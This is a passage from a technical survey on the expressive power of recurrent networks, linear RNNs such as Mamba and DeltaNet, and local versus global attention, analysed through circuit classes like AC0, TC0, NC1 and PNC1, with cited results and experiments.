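Nonlinear RNNs can have the same limit. Knorozova and Ronca (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, study networks whose neurons form a sequence, so that each neuron reads its own previous state, the current token and the neurons before it, but never a later neuron. A neuron with the sign function updates its state by

x_t = sign(w·x_{t−1} + v_t),

where a feedforward network computes v_t from the token and the earlier neurons. If w = 1, any v_t between −1 and 1 keeps the state, a larger one sets it to +1, and a smaller one resets it to −1. Neurons with the smooth function tanh can do the same if w is above 1. At or below 1, a stored value would fade towards zero when the input is zero.

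Cascades with positive weights on the neurons' own states recognise exactly the star-free languages, for both sign and tanh. A single negative weight lets a cascade recognise languages that are not star-free. With w = −1, a small v_t flips the state instead of keeping it, so the neuron can distinguish even lengths from odd ones. Such a neuron cannot keep its state, so it belongs in the second row of the first table. A cascade of sign neurons therefore stays in AC0 whatever the signs of its weights, because a circuit can find each neuron's last write in turn.

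To let the same neuron both keep and flip its state, Knorozova and Ronca multiply the state by the input instead of adding them. Alternatively, if connections can run in both directions, sign and tanh networks can recognize all the regular languages. A circuit can then no longer simulate the neurons one at a time, because each neuron's writes depend on the others' earlier states.

### A bit that flips

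The smallest RNN outside AC0 has one bit of state and the update

h_t = h_{t−1} XOR x_t.

This computes Parity, and a ReLU RNN can do it with two units:

u_t = max(u_{t−1} − 2v_{t−1} + x_t, 0)
v_t = max(u_{t−1} − 2v_{t−1} + x_t − 1, 0)

The parity so far is u_t − 2v_t. On the input 11, the pair (u, v) goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1), so the parity goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The units only hold the values 0, 1 and 2, so a few bits of precision are enough for inputs of any length.

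No AC0 family can simulate this two-unit RNN, because the RNN computes Parity and no AC0 family does. Li and colleagues proved that AC0 circuits can simulate every constant-precision transformer that rounds after each addition and caps its totals. So at constant precision, the RNN computes a function that no such transformer can compute correctly at every input length. This separation is unconditional because it depends only on the proven lower bound for Parity.

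The separation doesn't extend to higher precision, because softmax transformers whose precision grows with n can compute Parity. At higher precision, the comparison has to use the S5 word problem. A one-layer RNN that applies a nonlinear function at each step can recognise any regular language, including this one, as Merrill and colleagues note in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. A transformer with logarithmic precision cannot recognise the S5 language if TC0 and NC1 differ.

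### Diagonal linear RNNs are in TC0

Mamba and the earlier state-space model S4 turn out to share this limit with transformers. Merrill and colleagues start by writing the state of a linear RNN as a sum over the tokens,

h_i = Σ_j (A_i · A_{i−1} · … · A_{j+1}) b_j,

where A_k is the matrix for token k and b_j is what token j adds to the state. A circuit can compute all the terms in parallel, and TC0 circuits can add n numbers. What remains is the product of matrices in each term. There are two cases in which TC0 circuits can compute it:

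- **The matrices are diagonal**, as in Mamba. The product then separates into one product of ordinary numbers for each coordinate, and TC0 circuits can multiply n numbers.
- **The matrix is the same for every token**, as in S4. The product is then a power of one fixed matrix, which is also in TC0.

The first case extends to matrices that become diagonal after one shared change of coordinates. So at logarithmic precision, neither S4 nor Mamba can solve the S5 word problem unless TC0 equals NC1. An earlier paper argued that linear state-space models can simulate general RNNs, but its construction needed an unlimited number of layers.

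This shortcut does not work for general matrices because, unlike with diagonal matrices, the order of multiplication can change the product. If the matrix can depend on the token in any way, a single layer can recognise every regular language. For each symbol, the layer uses a matrix of zeros and ones that maps each state of the automaton to the next.

### Negative eigenvalues and Parity

A diagonal model can compute Parity at logarithmic precision by counting the ones and checking whether the total is odd. But the count grows with the input length, and the output network has to compute remainders, which is hard to learn. It is simpler to store one bit and flip it at each 1, but a linear RNN needs a gate of −1 to do this, and Mamba's gates are always positive.

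*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extends this obstacle to matrices that aren't diagonal. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix multiplies some direction, and a diagonal matrix's eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. At finite precision, a linear RNN can compute Parity only if some layer has a matrix with a negative or non-real eigenvalue. On a string of ones, the layer applies the same matrix at every step, so its state depends on the powers of the eigenvalues. Powers of 0.5 shrink and powers of 2 grow, while powers of −1 alternate as parity does.

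DeltaNet is a linear RNN with the matrix

A = I − β·k·kᵀ,

where the token determines the unit vector k and the number β. This matrix leaves all directions at right angles to k unchanged and multiplies the direction of k by 1 − β. In the original design β lies between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative and DeltaNet fails on Parity just as Mamba does. Grazzi and colleagues let β go up to 2. For Mamba, they replace each gate s by 2s − 1. Neither change adds any computation, and since no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in size, the state stays stable on long inputs. Both changes also let trained models learn Parity.

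Allowing −1 takes a fixed-precision diagonal model out of AC0 but leaves it inside TC0. It still cannot count modulo 3, because powers of a real number never repeat with period 3. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number that isn't a power of two requires products of matrices with eigenvalues that aren't real. A rotation by 120 degrees has such eigenvalues and returns to its starting point after three steps, but diagonal gates can produce it only if they are complex. Sarrof and colleagues show that diagonal models with complex gates that depend on the token recognise every regular language known to be in TC0.

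### Reflections and permutations

With β = 2, DeltaNet's matrix is a reflection, and two reflections in mirrors 60 degrees apart make a rotation by 120 degrees. Reflections can also swap coordinates. If k = (1, −1, 0)/√2, then

I − 2·k·kᵀ =
[0 1 0]
[1 0 0]
[0 0 1],

which exchanges the first two coordinates and leaves the third alone. Any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps. A single layer that multiplies four such matrices for each token can therefore solve the S5 word problem, at about four times the cost per token. Standard DeltaNet has one matrix per token, but it can manage with one layer if every permutation is at most a swap, or if the input spells out each permutation over four tokens.

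Grazzi and colleagues show that stacking such layers is enough to recognize every regular language. Their construction again uses the theorem of Krohn and Rhodes, but with permutations as well as resets. An automaton with q states takes 2^q layers in the worst case, though they conjecture that a number proportional to q is enough. At fixed precision the state remains finite, so these models are in NC1. Because they solve the S5 word problem, they are as hard to simulate as anything in that class.

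### When capped arithmetic is no longer linear

The upper bounds for linear RNNs assume that the step-by-step update and the sum over all tokens give the same result. Merrill and colleagues prove their bound for the sum and treat the difference as negligible. Grazzi and colleagues work with exact powers of a matrix and then limit the precision of the result. Capping every intermediate value makes the update nonlinear, which can make the network much more powerful.

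This affects a question that Alsmann and colleagues leave open, which is whether their recurrent models can compute anything outside AC0. They show that a model with one fixed matrix for all tokens can count positions modulo m by moving a single 1 around m coordinates. Combining such layers with diagonal ones is enough to recognize all the regular languages in AC0, the same class that masked hard attention recognizes with periodic position encodings. The known upper bound is TC0, but they think the true limit is more likely AC0 because they found no mechanism that would compute Parity.

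But a fixed matrix can compute Parity if sums stop at the largest number. Suppose values run from −8 to 8. Let E0, E1, O0 and O1 be four coordinates, where the letter stands for an even or odd number of ones before the current bit, and the digit for the current bit. The coordinate that describes the current situation should be positive, and the other three negative. The count is now even if the previous situation was E0 or O1, and odd if it was E1 or O0. So the update is

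new E0 and E1 = 2·E0 + 2·O1 ± 4
new O0 and O1 = 2·O0 + 2·E1 ± 4,

with +4 for the coordinate whose digit matches the current bit and −4 for the other. The computer caps every product and partial sum at ±8. On the input 11:

| | E0 | E1 | O0 | O1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| After the first 1 | −4 | 4 | −8 | −4 |
| After the second 1 | −8 | −4 | −4 | 4 |

O1 is positive at the end because the count was odd before the last bit and that bit was a 1, which makes the total even. The matrix's eigenvalues are all 4 or 0, so in exact arithmetic it could not produce this alternation. The cap provides the nonlinearity that an ordinary RNN gets from a nonlinear function.

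Practical linear RNNs avoid overflow because their designers keep the matrices from enlarging the state. Designers also train these models by combining steps in pairs, which under capped arithmetic would give different results from running the steps in order. The theorems about exact linear updates are therefore the better guide to real models. Still, the circuit class of a "linear RNN at fixed precision" depends on what happens on overflow.

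### Linear RNNs at higher precision

Linear RNNs that can all solve the S5 word problem differ in power once their precision can grow with the input. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill and colleagues measure the difference with circuits whose gates add, subtract or multiply two integers instead of operating on bits. A language is in PNC1 if such circuits, with polynomial size and logarithmic depth, output a positive number exactly for the strings in the language. PNC1 contains NC1 and lies inside L, but no one has proved that it differs from either.

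PNC1 circuits can simulate every linear RNN that calculates with exact fractions. The circuit multiplies the RNN's matrices in pairs over about log n rounds, each of constant depth, and then checks whether the output is positive.

DeltaNet and RWKV-7, another recent linear RNN, reach this upper bound. With four layers, each can multiply a sequence of 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 and test whether the top left entry of the product is positive, which is PNC1-complete. At each token, a layer can multiply its state only by a diagonal matrix minus the outer product of two vectors. The first three layers therefore rewrite each block of input matrices as a product of matrices of this form, and the fourth multiplies them.

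The construction needs high precision because the entries can become very large. If all the entries are 1, the product of a thousand such matrices has entries of 3⁹⁹⁹, a number with 477 digits. At constant precision, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 are finite automata and therefore in NC1.

Permutation-diagonal models remain in NC1 even with exact fractions. Each token's matrix has at most one non-zero entry per column, so applying it moves the coordinates, possibly merging some, and rescales them. The product of two such matrices has the same form. A circuit can first compose the moves, as it would for a finite automaton, and then multiply the scaling factors along each path. These models can recognise all regular languages, so they can solve NC1-complete problems. Whether they are strictly weaker than DeltaNet depends on whether NC1 and PNC1 differ.

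### Nonlinear RNNs and graph paths

A nonlinear RNN can compare a token with its current state and update the state according to the result. Merrill and colleagues use this ability to follow a path through a graph in which each node has at most one outgoing edge. The input lists the edges in the order of their starting nodes, and every edge leads to a later node. For example, take the edges 1→3, 2→5, 3→4 and 4→6, with start 1 and target 6. The RNN starts with node 1 in its state, replaces it with 3 at the first edge, keeps 3 at the second, moves to 4 at the third, and reaches 6 at the fourth.

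The state only has to store a few numbers up to about n, so logarithmic precision is enough. A linear RNN cannot run the same procedure directly, because the effect of an edge depends on whether its starting node equals the remembered node.

The problem is L-complete even though the edges come in a convenient order. Given a graph with m edges in any order, one can make m copies of it and redirect each edge to lead from one copy to the next. Every path then moves forward through the copies, and the edges can be listed in that order. An algorithm with logarithmic memory can also simulate any nonlinear RNN of logarithmic precision, since it can store the current state, compute the next one and overwrite the old one.

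At polynomial precision, nonlinear RNNs can solve P-complete problems. A single number s can hold a stack of bits. Pushing a bit v onto the stack replaces s with v + s/2, and the top bit is 1 exactly when s is at least 1. If s = 0.5, pushing a 1 gives 1.25. To remove it, the network subtracts the top bit and doubles the result, which gives 0.5 again. With several such stacks, an RNN can simulate any ordinary computer program for as many steps as it has tokens, and blank tokens at the end of the input provide enough steps for any polynomial-time algorithm. The method needs about one binary digit for each stored bit, so it fails on real hardware once the stack has more bits than the number format can hold.

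### Expressive power against parallel running time

Results showing that an RNN can solve harder problems also imply limits on how far parallel hardware can speed it up. If an architecture can solve an L-complete problem, then any method of simulating it in logarithmic depth would also solve every problem in L in logarithmic depth. The scale below combines the theorems with the depth figures that Merrill and colleagues give for current context lengths. Depth refers to circuits whose gates take two inputs, and the last column omits constant factors.

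| Architecture | Precision | Upper bound | Depth | At 64,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformers, S4, Mamba | logarithmic | TC0 | log n | 16–20 |
| Permutation-diagonal RNNs | polynomial | NC1 | log n | 16–20 |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | polynomial | PNC1 | log n · log* n | 48–60 |
| Nonlinear RNNs | logarithmic | L | (log n)² | 256–400 |
| Nonlinear RNNs | polynomial | P | no shortcut known | 64,000–1 million |

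The term log* n is the number of times one must take a logarithm to bring n down to a small constant. It grows so slowly that Merrill and colleagues put it at 3 for these lengths. If the conjectures about the classes hold, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 are therefore considerably more powerful than transformers with only a small increase in depth. A nonlinear RNN of logarithmic precision needs 16 to 20 times the depth of a transformer, which is still far less than processing a million tokens one by one.

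Depth matters most in training and when a model reads a long prompt, because all the tokens are available at once. When a model generates text, it has to produce tokens one after another, so the advantage of parallel processing largely disappears.

Recent methods for training nonlinear RNNs in parallel fit this scale. They guess all the states, replace the update with a linear approximation, solve that in parallel, and repeat until the states stop changing. For systems with predictable dynamics, the running time grows as (log n)². Improving on that for all nonlinear RNNs of logarithmic precision would require shallower circuits for every problem in L, and no one knows whether these exist. Merrill and colleagues do not settle whether the extra power of nonlinear RNNs is worth the additional running time in practice.

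## Fixed windows and bounded context: what the assumption buys

A model whose output depends only on the last few tokens is in AC0 whatever its architecture. Suppose the output depends on w tokens and each token takes b bits. By the lookup lemma, a table with 2^(wb) rows computes the output, and the table has polynomial size if wb is at most a constant times log n. The proof does not depend on attention, recurrent states, precision or running time.

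When the input length n is a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so a table with n rows covers a window of 20 single-bit tokens. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 words takes 17 bits, so n rows cover one word and n² rows cover two. A window of 100 words takes 1,700 bits, so its table needs about n^85 rows, or roughly 10^512.

If w and b stay fixed as n grows, even this enormous table has constant size. The output then depends on a fixed number of bits, so constant-depth circuits with two-input gates can compute it. Such a model is far weaker than AC0, whose circuits can check whether an input of any length contains two ones in a row.

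A window on each attention head is a looser limit than a window on the output. If every head can read the previous k tokens, each layer carries information k positions forward, and L layers carry it Lk positions. With 40 layers and k = 1,000, the output can depend on 40,000 tokens. (This is for a single pass; a text generator can also copy old information into new tokens before it leaves the window.)

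### Longer windows for machines with few states

An RNN with few states allows much longer windows. Suppose it has S possible states, where S is a constant, and its output depends on the last (log n)² tokens, starting from a known state. At a million tokens that is a window of 400. A plain table would exceed polynomial size even for single-bit tokens, but a circuit can do better by trying out the states the RNN might pass through:

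1. Cut the window into log n blocks of log n tokens each.
2. List every possible sequence of states at the ends of the blocks. There are S^(log n) sequences, which equals n^(log₂ S) and is therefore polynomial.
3. For each block and each pair of states, use a table to check whether the block takes the RNN from the first state to the second.
4. For each sequence, take the AND of its block checks. Then take the OR over all sequences that end in an accepting state.

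For example, take the parity of the nine bits 110 101 111, split into three blocks of three. There are 2³ = 8 possible sequences of states. The sequence 0, 0, 1 passes, because the first two blocks contain two ones each and leave the parity at 0, while the third contains three ones and changes it to 1. The sequence 0, 1, 0 fails at the second block. An RNN goes through only one sequence of states on a given input, so exactly one sequence passes.

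If we write each table as an AND of ORs, its top gate merges with the AND in step 4, and the circuit has depth 3. To cover (log n)³ tokens, we use windows of (log n)² tokens as the blocks and replace the tables with the circuits just built. Each further power of log n adds only one layer, because neighbouring layers merge as they do in the tree for Parity. They can merge because a block fails to reach a given state exactly when it reaches a different one, so we can write each check with either an OR or an AND on top. The number of sequences per block stays at S^(log n), so the circuit remains polynomial in size for any fixed power.

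| Window | Length when n is about a million | Circuit depth |
|---|---|---|
| log n | 20 | 2 |
| (log n)² | 400 | 3 |
| (log n)³ | 8,000 | 4 |
| (log n)⁴ | 160,000 | 5 |
| (log n)⁵ | 3,200,000 | 6 |

A large vocabulary makes the block tables huge, since a block of 20 tokens of 17 bits each needs n^17 rows. The circuit can avoid this by also trying every possible state after each token inside a block. This adds one layer, but each token and pair of states then needs a table of only 2^17 = 131,072 rows.

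The number of states is harder to get around. The S5 word problem needs 120 states, so a million tokens give 120^20 sequences, which is about 4 × 10^41, or roughly n^6.9. A state made of a thousand 16-bit numbers gives n^16,000. Both counts are polynomial in n, but no one could build circuits that large. If the state may grow to log n bits, the number of states S equals n and there are n^(log n) sequences. That is more than polynomial, so the construction fails even in theory.

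The same construction works for attention over a window. At constant precision, the running total inside softmax has a fixed number of possible values, so adding up the window is a finite-state process. This holds even if the arithmetic wraps around on overflow, although wraparound would let attention over the whole input compute Parity. The construction also works if the number of states grows slowly with n. A count of ones over (log n)² bits has (log n)² + 1 possible values, and cutting each block into log n / log log n parts instead of log n parts keeps the number of sequences polynomial. AC0 circuits can therefore also decide Majority on such a window.

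The construction fails when the window is the whole input. Blocks of 20 bits divide a million bits into about 52,000 blocks, and a two-state RNN would have 2^52,000 possible state sequences. More levels reduce this number, but reaching n tokens takes about log n / log log n levels, so the depth grows with n. With a fixed number k of levels, the number of sequences for an RNN with S states grows as S^(n^(1/k)). Håstad's lower bound shows that no circuit of depth k + 1 can do much better for Parity.

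This difference doesn't show at a million tokens, because a window of (log n)⁵ is longer than the input. The window becomes shorter than the input at about six million tokens.

### Recurrent networks that forget

Nothing in the definition of an RNN gives it a window, because the state can carry information forward indefinitely. An RNN acquires a window if its updates shrink differences between states. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call an RNN stable if there is a number λ < 1 such that

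‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ·‖h − h′‖

for all states h and h′ and every input x. Two copies of a stable RNN that start in different states and read the same text move closer together at every token. One can therefore start the RNN from zero k tokens before the end and obtain nearly the same final state.

The required k follows from a geometric series. Let C be the furthest that one token can move the state. The state's size then never exceeds C + λC + λ²C + …, which is C/(1 − λ). Starting from zero creates an error of at most this size, and each token multiplies the error by at most λ. The final error is below ε if

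k ≥ log(C / ((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ).

With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives a window of 66 tokens for λ = 0.9 and 917 for λ = 0.99. The bound doesn't depend on input length. But for λ = 0.999999 the window is 18 million tokens, so a stable RNN can still retain everything in any text it is likely to process.

Hammer and Tiňo (2003) proved an earlier version of this result in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*. A definite memory machine is one whose output depends only on a fixed number of the latest inputs. If an RNN has small weights and a squashing function such as tanh, each update brings different states closer together, and a definite memory machine can approximate the RNN as closely as desired on inputs of any length. Conversely, RNNs of this kind can simulate every definite memory machine. Training commonly starts from small random weights.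 In *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo and Hammer describe how the states of a network with such weights form clusters before any training, and how one can use these clusters to build a finite-memory predictor.

These results only approximate the state, and a close approximation may still give a wrong answer. For example, the update h_t = (h_{t−1} + x_t)/2 halves the difference between any two states that receive the same input. When the inputs are bits, the state is a binary fraction whose digits list the entire input, with the latest bit first. An output function of unlimited precision could therefore read the first bit of any string. Ruling this out requires an output function that does not magnify small differences and an answer that stays a fixed margin away from the decision threshold.

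Rounding can also preserve old information. Suppose a state takes whole-number values and each update multiplies it by 0.9. A state of 4 becomes 3.6, which rounds back to 4, so it stays at 4 forever, while a state of 0 stays at 0. The margin must therefore also exceed these rounding effects.

With such a margin, a stable RNN computes a function of a fixed window and is in AC0, but it can compute very little of what AC0 circuits can. It cannot store a bit indefinitely, because that requires keeping two states apart, so it cannot report the first symbol of arbitrarily long strings. Cells that set, reset and keep a bit are enough to recognize all star-free languages, but they are not stable.

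Miller and Hardt tested whether practical tasks need more than this by training one-layer RNNs and LSTMs with and without constraints on the weights that guarantee stability. Lower numbers are better except for slot filling (labeling words in airline queries), where higher is better.

| Task and measure | RNN, free | RNN, stable | LSTM, free | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting notes in Bach chorales (negative log-likelihood) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
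| Slot filling (F1 score) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters (bits per character) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Requiring stability barely hurt the simple RNNs, but it made the LSTMs clearly worse at modelling language. Miller and Hardt argue that long memory doesn't explain this gap. Their conditions for stability in LSTMs are sufficient but stricter than necessary. They also fed the unconstrained LSTMs only real text and searched for the pair of starting states whose difference would shrink least. Even that difference shrank over about 80 characters or 100 words. They conjecture that feedforward networks can always approximate RNNs trained in practice.

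The evidence for the conjecture comes from small models and short dependencies. A hundred words is about a paragraph. The measurement also covers only text like the training data, so it doesn't show how the same LSTM would handle an input designed to test its memory. In one experiment, Miller and Hardt used a model truncated to 65 steps in place of the full RNN, which was impractical to train, so dependencies longer than 65 steps could not have affected the comparison.

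### Local attention

Transformers can be given a window by design through local attention, where each head reads only the k tokens before its position. Computation then grows in proportion to the input length instead of its square. Many models mix local heads with global ones. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, Li and Cotterell (2026) determine what each arrangement can recognise at constant precision without position encodings. Their earlier paper showed that global heads correspond to temporal logic with the operator "past". Local heads with a window of one add the operator "yesterday", where "yesterday ψ" holds at a position if ψ held at the previous position.

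| Heads | Operators | A language they recognise | A language they cannot recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, window of one | yesterday | ends with ab | starts with a |
| Global | past | starts with a | ends with a |
| Both | past and yesterday | contains an a directly followed by a b | brackets nested at most two deep |

Local heads alone recognise exactly the definite languages, in which a fixed number of final symbols determines whether a string belongs. Neither local nor global heads can replace the other, and a mixture recognises more than either kind alone. But even one global head can make the output depend on the whole input, so the fixed-window argument no longer applies and the AC0 bound again depends on precision and rounding.

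Mixed attention still cannot recognize all star-free languages, because it fails on balanced brackets nested up to two deep. Reading "()" leaves the number of open brackets unchanged, whether that number is 0 or 1, so the local heads cannot distinguish the two cases within a long run of these pairs. The global heads don't help, because the number can switch between 0 and 1 any number of times.

A window of one is the most powerful local window. For every k above 1, local heads with window k recognise strictly fewer languages, whether or not the model also has global heads, because attention without position information doesn't register order. Suppose k = 2 and the task is to decide whether a string ends with a. At the end of both ababab and abababa, a head's window contains one a and one b. Later layers can use small differences from the start of the string, but each layer carries them only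 two positions further. If the alternation is long enough, a model with a given number of layers cannot distinguish two such strings.

Li and Cotterell mention two limits to this result. Replacing one head of window k can take up to k layers of window one, so at a fixed depth neither choice is always stronger. The advantage also disappears if the position encoding gives each position's remainder modulo some number no smaller than k, since a head can then pick out a position's immediate neighbour. The usual sine-and-cosine encodings don't quite provide this, because their frequencies are not rational.

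### Training local and global heads

Li and Cotterell also trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. They ran each configuration 15 times. In the hybrid models, half the heads were local. For models without position encodings, the table shows how far the best run got before its first mistake. A value of 500 means it made no mistakes.

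| Language | Local, k = 1 / 2 / 4 | Hybrid, k = 1 / 2 / 4 | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a | 500 / 42 / 172 | 500 / 334 / 85 | 74 |
| Ends with ab | 500 / 42 / 107 | 500 / 236 / 75 | 64 |
| Starts with a | 0 / 0 / 0 | 500 / 500 / 500 | 500 |
| Contains an a and, anywhere later, a b | 0 / 0 / 0 | 500 / 500 / 500 | 500 |
| Repeats ab | 0 / 0 / 0 | 500 / 500 / 500 | 132 |
| Contains an a directly followed by a b | 0 / 0 / 0 | 500 / 500 / 73 | 85 |
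| Letters a, b and d, then an a, then only c and d | 0 / 0 / 0 | 114 / 455 / 84 | 100 |
| Brackets nested at most two deep | 0 / 0 / 0 | 126 / 174 / 104 | 320 |

Hybrid models with a window of one made no mistakes on the six languages they can recognise in theory, and no model was perfect on the last two. On average, these hybrids classified 89.7 percent of the bracket strings correctly, compared with 66.7 percent for global models, although a global model had the longest error-free run.

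The measure exaggerates some failures. When tested on recognizing strings that end with the letter *a*, local models with k = 2 made their first error at about 42 symbols, but they still classified 99.7 percent of the test strings correctly. They have trouble with long alternations at the end of a string, which are rare. Ten random letters, each *a* or *b*, alternate perfectly about once in 500 tries, which would fit this error rate.

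The measure can also miss failures. With rotary position encodings, which give a head its distance from each token, local models with k = 4 made no mistakes on the bracket language at any length. With five layers, their output depends on at most the last 20 symbols, so they cannot detect an error that shows only further back, but the test strings apparently contained no such errors. Rotary encodings also let local models with larger windows solve the two "ends with" languages perfectly, but made the hybrids with a window of one worse at finding an a directly followed by a b.

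A window of one also had an advantage in a small experiment on ordinary text. Li and Cotterell trained 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with windows from 1 to 256 and three kinds of position encoding. With each encoding, the hybrid with a window of one had the lowest perplexity, below the global model's by 69.7, 15.2 and 11.5 points. They describe the experiment as a sanity check and warn that results might differ with larger models or datasets.

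### The finite-context objection

Even a model with only global attention has a maximum context length, so a finite table could list the output for every possible input. One could therefore object that theorems about inputs of unlimited length are irrelevant to deployed models.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) writes out this table. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a context of K, a language model is a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current one. The states are all texts of up to K tokens. Generating a token adds it to the text and, once the context is full, drops the oldest one. For T = 2 and K = 3 there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and Zekri and colleagues recover all the transition probabilities of a small trained model by giving it each of the 14 texts.

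For GPT-3, the table has about 10^9,632 non-zero entries, while the model trained on about 5 × 10^11 tokens. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that most of the possible contexts are not plausible language, so a realistic count should use the number of words that can sensibly follow a given text. The paper does not specify that number, but even if it were only ten, GPT-3's window would allow more than 10^2,000 contexts.

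So the existence of a table does not explain how a model with 175 billion weights computes the function. The size of the smallest circuit or network that computes it is a more useful measure. The definition of AC0 limits how that size may grow with input length, but not the size at any particular length. A depth-5 circuit with about 150,000 gates computes Parity on 4,096 bits, and the explicit lower bounds are far too weak to rule out anything at that length.

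The limits on harder tasks are also weak at practical context lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that for any regular language, a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can recognise all strings of up to n tokens. Their transformers use average hard attention and numbers of about log n bits. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which are the values without the rounding.) The S5 word problem is a regular language, so some 80-layer transformer solves it on inputs as long as a large book, even if TC0 and NC1 differ. The proof does not show whether training would find that transformer.

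Extra width doesn't substitute for depth in the same way. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers of fixed depth and polynomial width are still in TC0 if a simple algorithm can generate their weights. If TC0 differs from NC1, a fixed-depth transformer of this kind would therefore need more than polynomial width to solve the S5 word problem. This again describes how the required width grows with input length, but doesn't determine how wide a network must be for a thousand tokens.

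A second reply to the objection is that a deployed model uses the same weights at every length. One short description determines its behaviour on both ten tokens and a hundred thousand, whereas a table can contain unrelated answers for each length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves, as a consequence, that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on all strings of length up to some bound C, they agree on all strings. The proof combines the two into one automaton that enters an error state when their answers differ. The shortest string that leads to the error state never passes through the same state twice, so its length cannot exceed C.

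The same argument also limits how long the shortest misclassified string can be. If an automaton with M states doesn't recognise Parity, it misclassifies some string shorter than 2M symbols. But M can be enormous. A single vector of 64 numbers at 32 bits each has 2^2,048 possible values, so the guaranteed failure may be far beyond any context length in use.

The failures came much earlier in Li and Cotterell's experiments, where global models trained on up to 40 symbols made their first mistakes on "ends with a" by 75 symbols. In theory, these models cannot recognize that language. Asymptotic results can therefore predict which rules fail to carry over to longer inputs, but not the length at which they fail.

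One can also apply the asymptotic results to a succession of models. Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) compares trained weights to a nonuniform circuit family, because developers train new, larger networks as technology improves, and the new weights need not follow from the old ones by any simple rule. The lower bound for Parity covers nonuniform families, but only at constant depth. A reader of the post objected that newer models tend to have more layers, and the reply conceded that asymptotic theory is hard to match to real systems. If depth grows with the context, the constant-depth theorems no longer limit the succession. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula implies that adding four layers for each doubling of the context is enough to recognise any regular language.

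## Memory and size arguments: differences between the architectures that AC0 does not register

Index and bracket matching with bounded depth are both in AC0, but they require different resources from different networks. One small attention head can solve Index, while an RNN needs a state as large as the list. For brackets nested at most two deep, an RNN needs only three bits of memory, while a one-layer transformer has to grow with the input. Membership in AC0 doesn't reveal these differences because AC0 ignores polynomial factors in size, so a network of size log n and one of size n count the same. Finding them requires counting the bits that a network can carry from one part of the input to another.

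### Looking up an item in a list

Suppose an Index input gives a list of n bits first and the position afterwards. When an RNN has read the list but not yet the position, its state holds everything it still knows about the list. If two different lists led to the same state, the RNN would give the same answers for both, whatever position came next. But the lists differ somewhere, so at least one of those answers would be wrong. The 2ⁿ possible lists therefore need 2ⁿ different states, and a state of m numbers with b bits each must satisfy

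mb ≥ n.

Bhattamishra and colleagues derive this bound from communication complexity, which studies how many bits two people must exchange to compute a function of their combined inputs. Alice has the list and Bob has the position. Alice runs the RNN on the list and sends Bob the state, and Bob finishes the computation. Bob needs about n bits from Alice to be able to answer every question, so the state must have about n bits. The argument covers every update rule, including those of LSTMs, state-space models and attention without softmax. By a standard calculation, even an RNN that answers only 90 percent of random questions correctly needs at least 0.53n bits.

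Adding layers doesn't avoid the bound either. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) proves that a stack of recurrent layers behaves like a single layer with their combined state, so only the total memory matters. The order of the input matters much more. If the position comes before the list, an RNN can store the position, count up to it and keep the bit there, which takes only about 2·log₂ n bits of memory.

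The attention head uses the nearly perpendicular position vectors described in the background. Its query is the vector for the requested position, multiplied by a number η. The requested position then scores at least 3η/4 and every other position at most η/4, so softmax gives the requested position a weight of at least

exp(3η/4) / (exp(3η/4) + n·exp(η/4)).

This is at least 3/4 if η is 2·ln(3n), which is about 16 for a thousand items and 30 for a million. The weighted average is then at least 3/4 if the requested bit is 1 and at most 1/4 if it is 0, so the feedforward step can distinguish the two cases. A single layer with width and precision proportional to log n is enough.

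The comparison could be called unfair, because the transformer keeps a key and a value for every token and never has to compress the list. Bhattamishra and colleagues reply that practitioners usually compare models with equal numbers of parameters, not equal memory. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter language model that combines attention with DeltaNet-type recurrent layers. One of its recurrent layers has a state of 1.05 MiB, while a standard attention layer stores 512 MiB at 32,000 tokens. Even so, 1.05 MiB is about 8.8 million bits, enough for a list of about 520,000 tokens at 17 bits each. For a layer of that size, the theorem rules out perfect lookup only in longer lists.

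### Comparing strings and matching brackets

The Equality task asks whether the two halves of a string are the same. It is in AC0, since a circuit can compare all pairs of corresponding symbols at once and take the AND of the results. An RNN must store the entire first half to be correct on every input, but a two-layer transformer can solve the task with logarithmic width and precision. In the first layer, each position in the second half retrieves its counterpart from the first half and checks whether the two match. The second layer averages the mismatches and tests whether the result is zero.

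A single small layer isn't enough. A softmax head's output is one sum divided by another, so however the tokens are split between Alice and Bob, they can compute it by adding up their own terms and exchanging the results. For H heads of width m, Bhattamishra and colleagues' protocol uses 3mH(b + log n) bits. So if a task requires many bits of communication under some split of the input, a single layer must be large to solve it.

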